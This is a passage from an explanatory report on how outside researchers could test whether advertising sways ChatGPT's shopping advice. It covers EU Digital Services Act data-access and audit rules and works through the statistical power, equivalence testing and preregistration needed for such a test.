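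Results from a company's own tests still need outside checks. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) discusses a joint study by a company and academics in which temporary algorithm changes that the company had not disclosed affected the findings. An investigator who worked only with what OpenAI supplied could face the same problem.

### What European law will allow, and when

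Outsiders in the European Union will soon have a legal way to access some of these records. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, places extra duties on the largest services, and the European Commission designated ChatGPT one of them, a "very large online search engine", on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has four months, until January 2027, to meet these duties, according to *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. The Commission will supervise compliance together with Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

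It is not yet clear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. An OpenAI spokesperson told PYMNTS that "ChatGPT search" operates as a search service under the act (*ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*), which may suggest that OpenAI reads the duties more narrowly. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, observe that the designation doesn't appear to separate the two functions, and argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The scope matters for a test of ads because ChatGPT may give some shopping advice without searching.

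Article 39 imposes the most immediately useful duty, which is to keep a public, searchable repository of ads. Each entry must include the brand, the advertiser, who paid, when the ad ran, the main targeting criteria and the number of people it reached (Council of the European Union, 2022). Entries must stay available for a year after the ad last appears. A tester in Europe could then find most of the hidden advertisers among the comparison brands and get reliable campaign dates, without inferring them from the ads that a few accounts see. The repository may not help with campaigns that run only outside the EU.

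Article 40 gives researchers two levels of access. Paragraph 12 entitles researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, to data that is publicly accessible in the service's interface. They must be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding, so a marketing agency would probably not qualify. It is uncertain how this applies to a chatbot, because ChatGPT writes each answer for one user and most answers are never public. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) record preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access.

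Paragraph 4 lets vetted researchers request data that is not public. They must belong to a research organisation, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. Their research must concern *systemic risks*, the large-scale harms listed in Article 34, which include harm to consumer protection. A study of whether ads distort shopping advice could plausibly fit. Researchers apply through a national regulator, and the Irish regulator decides on requests for OpenAI's data. It has 80 working days to send OpenAI a formal request or explain why it won't. OpenAI then has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. An application made in early January might therefore lead to a request in late April, and the data would arrive after that.

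Vetted researchers could ask for logs, records of past experiments and, according to the Centre, documentation such as changelogs, which would help date changes like the one Seer noticed. But Article 40 only gives them access to data, so they could not make OpenAI withhold ads at random or delay a campaign. They could study such an experiment only if OpenAI had already run it.

Regulators have wider powers under paragraph 3, which lets the Commission or the Irish regulator require a company to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. The Council's 2022 text applied this power only to platforms, but the version in Prighter's *Article 40 Data access and scrutiny* includes search engines.

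Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year, at OpenAI's expense. The auditors check whether the company has met its duties under the act, and its promise about ads is not one of them. They could still examine that promise indirectly, by checking whether OpenAI has properly assessed the risk that advertising poses to consumers. They have far better access than any researcher. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) entitles them to data, staff, computer systems and test environments, and its preamble mentions tests on live systems. They must test an algorithm when they have reasonable doubts about what the company has told them, and outside evidence of risk can justify such doubts. A careful paired test by outsiders could therefore lead auditors to run a much more powerful one.

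The public may not see the results until the end of March 2028. The first audit covers a period that starts four months after the designation, around the beginning of January 2027, and the auditors have a year from then to finish their report. OpenAI must publish the report within three months of receiving it. It may remove confidential material from the published version, but must give the complete report to the Commission and the Irish regulator.

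## How many answers are needed: a worked design

Outsiders can test for an influence of ads without waiting for the auditors, but they need enough answers to detect one. *Power* is the chance that a test detects an effect of a stated size if that effect exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%.

This design covers ten advertisers, each in its own product category. The tester randomly sets Free accounts to ads on or Ads-Free, then asks each arm the same n questions, m times each. An answer scores 1 if it recommends the advertiser in the question's category and 0 if it doesn't. The assumed average mention rate is 30%, half of Alderway's in the earlier examples, because most advertisers will be less prominent.

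### The variance of the average gap

The variance of the gap measures how far it is likely to fall from its true value by chance. A score that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a variance of p(1 − p), or 0.21 when p is 30%. Averaging m answers to the same question divides this variance by m. The gap for that question is the difference between two such averages, one from each arm, so its variance is the sum of theirs, 2p(1 − p)/m.

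Ads may also influence some questions more than others. If T is the variance of the true shifts across questions, each question's gap has a variance of T + 2p(1 − p)/m, and averaging over n questions divides the total by n:

Var(average gap) = (T + 2p(1 − p)/m) / n

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives a more general version of this formula for comparing two AI models on the same questions, and uses it to calculate how many questions a test needs.

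The square root of the variance is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured gap and the true one. At the usual 5% threshold, counting gaps in either direction, the measured gap must be at least 1.960 standard errors from zero. For 80% of results to pass that mark, the true gap must be another 0.842 standard errors away, or 2.802 in all. If T is zero, this gives:

answers per arm = 2.802² × 2p(1 − p) / (true shift)²

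| True shift in the mention rate | Answers per arm |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,320 |
| 2 points | 8,240 |
| 1 point | 33,000 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of answers, because the shift is squared.

These figures are approximate. They use the variance for a 30% mention rate in both arms, but a five-point shift would raise one arm to 35%, where answers vary slightly more. The first figure would then be about 1,370. The figures could be too high by a larger margin if some questions produce the advertiser's name much more often than others. Miller's formula uses the average variance within each question, which would then be lower than 0.21. If the mention rate were 5% on half the questions and 55% on the other half, the average would still be 30%, but detecting a two-point shift would require only about 5,790 answers per arm.

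The tester gets this saving only by sending the same questions to both arms, so that differences between questions cancel out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), a study from Meta, gives an example with 164 programming problems. If the analysis ignores that both models answered the same problems, their scores must differ by 11 points for the result to be significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

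### More questions or more repeats

A tester who can collect 8,000 answers per arm could ask 100 questions 80 times each or 800 questions 10 times each. If ads shift every question equally, both plans have the same 79% power to detect a two-point shift.

The choice matters when the true shifts vary. If their standard deviation is ten points, T is 0.01. This would happen, for example, if ads raised the advertiser's mention rate by 52 points on one question in 26 and had no effect on the rest, an average shift of two points.

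| Questions | Repeats per arm | Power for an average shift of two points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 37% |
| 200 | 40 | 51% |
| 400 | 20 | 62% |
| 800 | 10 | 70% |
| 8,000 | 1 | 78% |

The formula shows why. Random variation between answers contributes 2p(1 − p)/(nm) to the variance, and nm is 8,000 in every row. The rest of the variance, T/n, shrinks only when the tester adds questions. With 100 questions, power cannot exceed 52%, however many times the tester repeats them.

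Repeats can help more when comparing two models than when scoring one, so studies of AI benchmarks can seem to disagree about their value. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured how closely repeated scores on a programming benchmark agreed, and its results imply that differences between problems caused 59% to 95% of the variance in a model's score. Repeats cannot reduce that part. Comparing two models problem by problem removes most of the effect of some problems being harder. Meta's Wang found that repeats usually help a lot in such comparisons, because random variation between answers tends to exceed the variation between problems. Wang's result is closer to a test that compares two arms, but it concerns benchmarks with a fixed list of problems, whereas a tester of ads can write more questions.

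The extra questions need to be different from each other. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) compared sets of 100 maths problems. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.65 points when every problem came from its own template, but 9.24 when the problems were variants of only ten templates. Part of this extra variation would cancel out in a comparison of two arms, but ads could also shift the answers to similar questions by similar amounts. If the 800 questions were 200 requests in four wordings each, and ads shifted all four wordings equally, the power would be 51%, not 70%.

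Real searches are a good source of varied questions. For *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) randomly chose commercial search terms that named no brand, drawing from different levels of popularity and allowing at most two terms on any narrow subject. A language model then turned each term into a question. They collected 19,200 answers to 80 basic questions, so their analysis counted each question, rather than each answer, as one piece of evidence. They used a *bootstrap*, which draws a new set of questions at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and keeps all the answers to each question drawn. They did this 1,000 times to measure how much the result depended on which questions they chose.

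A tester needs to allow for that only when making a claim about all similar questions. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a system's performance on a particular set of questions from its performance on all similar ones. For a claim about 400 particular questions, T drops out of the formula, and 20 repeats give 79% power instead of 62%. The permutation test is for this narrower kind of claim, since it shuffles accounts but not questions. That is enough to test OpenAI's promise, because influence on even some of the questions would break it. A tester who wants to estimate the average effect on shopping advice should also bootstrap the questions.

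A small pilot may not give a reliable estimate of T. With 50 questions and ten repeats per arm, random variation alone would give the gaps a variance of 0.042. If the tester measured 0.052, the best estimate of T would be 0.01. But a variance estimated from 50 questions is typically wrong by about a fifth, which here is also about 0.01, so T could easily be zero. Planning for many questions is safer and has little downside if T turns out to be small.

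A pilot is a better way to measure how much repeated answers vary. In *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), Żatuchin, whose company sells audits of this kind, analysed how many brands three AI systems named in answer to 250 questions. Differences between questions and systems accounted for 84% of the variance, and differences between repeats of the same question accounted for 16%. If one advertiser's mention rate varied similarly, the 8,240 answers would be more than enough, but a count of brands is a different measure and may not be a good guide. Żatuchin also simulated tests that used a single question. Five answers per arm gave a 15% to 19% chance of detecting a large difference in the number of brands, and an 80% chance required 15 to 25 answers per arm.

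### Comparison brands and coding errors

The figures so far are for the advertiser's gap alone. The difference in differences also subtracts the gap for a comparison brand, which adds random variation. If both brands have a 30% mention rate and appear in answers independently, the variance doubles, and detecting a two-point effect takes about 16,500 answers per arm.

The two brands may not appear independently in an answer. If *r* is the correlation between their mentions, the comparison multiplies the required sample by 2(1 − *r*). Long answers tend to name both brands, which makes *r* positive. At *r* = 0.3, the tester would need about 11,500 answers. If the brands compete for a few places in short answers, *r* is negative. At *r* = −0.2, the tester would need about 19,800 answers.

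The tester can keep the sample smaller by using more comparison brands and counting them in the answers already collected. The average of three independent comparison brands has a third of the variance of one, so the sample grows by a third, to about 11,000, instead of doubling.

Coding mistakes increase the sample as well. *Sensitivity* is the share of genuine recommendations that the coding program finds, and *specificity* is the share of other answers that it correctly leaves out. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relationship:

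measured rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

The last term is the same in both arms, so it cancels out. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, this factor is 0.85. A true gap of two points shrinks to 1.7, and the tester needs about 11,500 answers per arm to detect it.

A good program does much better. In the Bali restaurant audit, Pitenin reported that the program for extracting venue names found 99.1% of them, and that 97.6% of the names it extracted were correct. For a brand with a 30% mention rate, equally accurate coding would give a factor of about 0.98, a negligible loss.

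*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to correct a measured rate by checking the program against human-labelled answers. For a gap between arms, this means dividing by the factor. The correction restores the size of the gap but not the lost power, because it also enlarges the standard error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the factor is small. For example, a measured gap of 0.4 points becomes 2 points if the factor is 0.2, but 2.7 points if the factor is estimated at 0.15. Using one factor for both arms is also wrong if the program makes different mistakes in each, as in the "Alder Way" example.

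### When only some answers carry an ad

Answers without an ad dilute any effect of a matched ad. If about 26% of answers carry an ad, as SE Ranking found, a two-percentage-point effect on those answers would raise the overall mention rate by only 0.52 points. Detecting that would take about 122,000 answers per arm, nearly 15 times as many as if every answer carried an ad.

Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes that any advertiser's ad could help Alderway. If only Alderway's own ads could help it, and Alderway bought a tenth of the ads, they would affect 2.6% of answers. Detecting the effect would take about 12 million answers per arm.

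The tester needs far fewer answers if the questions attract many ads. Evertune found a 72% ad rate for prompts containing phrases such as "under $300", and at that rate the test would need about 15,900 answers instead of 122,000. Brands that buy a large share of the ads in their category are also better to test than brands whose ads seldom appear.

The week in which all 40 accounts have ads on can guide this choice. It produces only 2,800 answers, so a tester with 800 candidate questions would have three or four answers to each. That is too few to judge individual questions, but enough to compare categories or types of wording. The tester should choose before the main test, based only on how often ads appeared.

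Keeping only the answers that came with an ad would be a mistake. Suppose ads have no influence and both arms recommend Alderway 30% of the time, but the system shows an ad with 40% of the answers that recommend Alderway and 20% of the others. About 46% of the answers with an ad would then recommend Alderway, compared with 30% in the ad-free arm, even though the ads changed nothing.

| Out of 1,000 ad-enabled answers | With an ad | Without an ad | Total |
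|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend Alderway | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Don't recommend Alderway | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Among the 260 answers with an ad, 46% recommend Alderway. Comparing that rate with the 30% in the Ads-Free arm would produce a false gap of 16 points. Choosing questions in advance avoids this error because both arms then get the same questions, and the tester keeps every answer.

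If the tester assumes that ads influence only the answers they accompany, dividing the overall gap by the ad rate gives the effect on those answers. For example, an overall gap of 0.52 points and an ad rate of 0.26 give an effect of two points. The division increases the margin of error by the same factor, so it makes the result easier to interpret but doesn't reduce the number of answers needed.

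### Hundreds of answers from one account

With 20 accounts in each arm, 8,240 answers per arm works out to 412 per account. As with the permutation test, the tester can't treat answers from the same account as independent.

Even small differences between accounts reduce the test's power. If the accounts' underlying mention rates have a standard deviation of three percentage points, the power to detect a two-point effect falls from 80% to 39%. Collecting more answers from the same accounts could not raise power above 56%, but spreading the same 8,240 answers over 100 accounts per arm would raise it to 67%.

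Miller describes the same problem in reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. On one test, the standard error tripled when the calculation accounted for questions sharing a passage.

Swapping all the accounts between the arms halfway through costs less than opening new ones and restores power to about 80%. Power would stay below that level if accounts changed during the test or if ads affected some accounts more than others.

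### Why finding no difference is not enough

A tester who collected 1,000 answers per arm and measured a gap of one point would find no significant difference. The 95% confidence interval would run from −3 to 5 points, so the data would be compatible with either no influence or a substantial one. With this many answers, the tester would miss a true two-point effect about 84% of the time.

*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls reporting such a result as "no effect" one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. An *equivalence test* can support the claim that an effect is smaller than a stated limit, though no test can show that it is exactly zero. The usual version uses two one-sided tests. With a limit of two points, the first tests whether the data rule out a gap of +2 or more, and the second whether they rule out a gap of −2 or less. Both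 tests pass at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and +2.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives a formula for the sample size when the true effect is zero. For this design it becomes:

answers per arm = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) / limit²

With a 30% mention rate and a two-point limit, the design needs about 9,000 answers per plan. The standard error is then 0.68 points, and the 90% interval extends 1.12 points either side of the measured gap. The test therefore succeeds if the measured gap is smaller than about 0.88 points.

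| Measured gap | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | −0.6 to 1.6 | −0.8 to 1.8 | Any effect is probably smaller than two points |
| 1.2 points | 0.1 to 2.3 | −0.1 to 2.5 | Undetermined |
| 1.6 points | 0.5 to 2.7 | 0.3 to 2.9 | Ads-on accounts recommend advertisers more often |

The middle row is the awkward one. The test has found neither a significant difference nor equivalence, and the tester should say so.

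The 1.282 in the formula is easy to get wrong. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses 0.842, the value for an ordinary test with 80% power. That would give about 6,500 answers here, but a sample of that size has only about 60% power because an equivalence test can fail on either side. The paper's main criticism is still sound. It examined 16 claims that a compressed AI model, one made smaller so that it is cheaper to run, performed as well as the original, and none had a limit set in advance.

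Lakens's formula also assumes that the true gap is zero. If the gap were one point, the test with 9,000 answers would succeed only 42% of the time, even though one point is within the limit. Reaching 80% power would take about 26,000 answers.

There is no standard limit for how much ads may change chatbot advice. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what size of effect would matter in practice, and recommend explaining the choice. They mention that drug regulators treat two products as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio between them lies within 0.80 and 1.25. With that range, ads could move a 30% mention rate to anything between 24% and 37.5%, which seems far too generous for a promise of no influence. A limit of two percentage points is stricter, but it would still allow 20,000 extra recommendations in every million answers.

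The limit applies to the average across all answers, with or without ads. If ads appear with 26% of answers, an overall effect just under two points could mean an effect of more than seven points on the answers that carry ads. To limit the effect on those answers to two points, a tester would need to set the overall limit at 0.52 points.

An average can also stay the same when results on individual questions change in opposite directions. Singh found 145 comparisons in which a compressed model and its original scored exactly the same, but in 128 of them the two models had answered different questions correctly. Similarly, ads could raise advertisers' mention rates on some questions and lower them on others, leaving the average unchanged. Unusually large variation between questions may reveal this, but detecting it takes many repeats.

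### Many brands and many outcomes

The tester could measure four outcomes for each of the ten advertisers: the mention rate, the first brand named, the number of words and the tone. That makes 40 tests. If ads had no influence and the tests were independent, an average of two tests would be significant at the 5% level, and there would be an 87% chance of at least one significant result. Someone could then publish only the results for the most striking brand.

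The simplest protection is to choose one main outcome, such as the difference in differences in mention rates, averaged over all ten advertisers. This needs no correction, and it combines the answers from every category. Dividing the 5% threshold by 40 instead would require about 17,400 answers per arm for each brand to detect a two-point shift in its own mention rate, or 174,000 for all ten.

For the secondary outcomes, the tester can use a less strict method, the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, as Monaco and colleagues, Pitenin and the Stanford team all did. The tester sorts the 40 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/40, the second with 0.05 × 2/40, and so on. The last one that falls below its threshold counts as a finding, as do all the smaller ones. The procedure aims to keep the average share of false findings to no more than 5%. In Pitenin's study,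 restaurants with more recent reviews seemed more likely to appear in AI recommendations, with an odds ratio of 1.41 and a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.96. The correction raised the p-value to 0.054, just above the 0.05 cutoff, and Pitenin described the result only as suggestive.

Averaging over ten brands supports a claim about those ten. The precision of a claim about advertisers in general is limited by the number of brands as well as the number of questions. If the effect also varied between brands with a standard deviation of three points, the power of the test with 800 questions and ten repeats would fall from 70% to 36%. Spreading the same 800 questions over 40 brands would raise it to 57%.

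### Registering the analysis in advance

Many of these choices could change the result, so the tester should publish them in a dated plan before collecting answers for the main test. The plan should list the questions, brand pairs, main outcome, statistical test, equivalence limit and number of answers. It should also cover how the tester will handle blocked accounts, missing answers and comparison brands that begin to advertise.

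The plan needs to be precise. Pitenin registered a requirement that the coding be at least 95% accurate, but didn't say how to measure accuracy. The program passed when judged on individual venue names but failed when judged on whole answers, coding 84.0% of them correctly at first and 91.5% after corrections. Pitenin reported all these figures, so readers can judge for themselves, but the requirement didn't settle whether the coding was accurate enough.

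The plan should also include the test's end date. A tester who analysed the data after each fifth of the answers, and stopped at the first p-value below 5%, would have about a 14% chance of a false positive. Even a single extension, like Liu's in the travel-agent experiment, can raise the false-positive rate. If a tester always doubled the sample once after missing the threshold, the rate would rise from 5% to about 8%. Planning two analyses from the start, and requiring a p-value below about 2.9% at each, keeps the overall rate at 5%.

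Running the analysis on invented answers first, with and without an artificial effect, is a useful check that the program finds an effect only when there is one. But invented data can end up in the real results. The first version of Żatuchin's paper recommended fixed numbers of repeats based on figures that turned out to match the output of a synthetic data generator, because a later step in the program had replaced the real files. Żatuchin corrected the paper and withdrew the recommendations. Publishing the raw answers and the program along with the plan would give others a chance to notice such a mistake.

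### How long the test would take

Wang and colleagues at Stanford limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours. At that pace, a tester working day and night would collect 1,200 answers a day for both arms together. But they used paid accounts, and the Ads-Free limit is probably much lower. Automated collection may also break OpenAI's terms. The last column of the table therefore shows how long 40 volunteers would need if each asked ten questions a day.

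| Aim | Answers per arm | At 150 questions per three hours | With 40 volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a five-point shift | 1,320 | 2 days | 7 days |
| Detect a two-point shift | 8,240 | 14 days | 41 days |
| Show that any shift is below two points | 9,000 | 15 days | 45 days |
| Detect a one-point shift | 33,000 | 55 days | 165 days |
| Detect a two-point shift on the 26% of answers with ads | 122,000 | 203 days | 610 days |

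These times leave out comparison brands and coding errors. Both increase the required sample, and their effects multiply, which can make a poor design impossible to carry out. One comparison brand doubles the last row's sample, and a coding factor of 0.85 multiplies it by another 1.4, to about 340,000 answers per arm. The 40 volunteers would need more than four and a half years to collect them. Using three comparison brands instead of one, and questions with a 72% ad rate, would cut the sample to about 30,000 answers per arm, or five months of collection.

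That still assumes the ads on the screen belong to the brands in the test. If those brands bought only half of the ads, the number of answers needed would rise to about 118,000 per arm, and the volunteers would need nearly 20 months. Detecting a ten-point effect on the same answers would take about 4,700 per arm, which they could collect in 24 days. A small group of outsiders can therefore realistically look for a large effect of matched ads, or a moderate effect that reaches every answer in ad-enabled accounts. Detecting a two-point effect of matched ads would take several hundred volunteers or OpenAI's own records.
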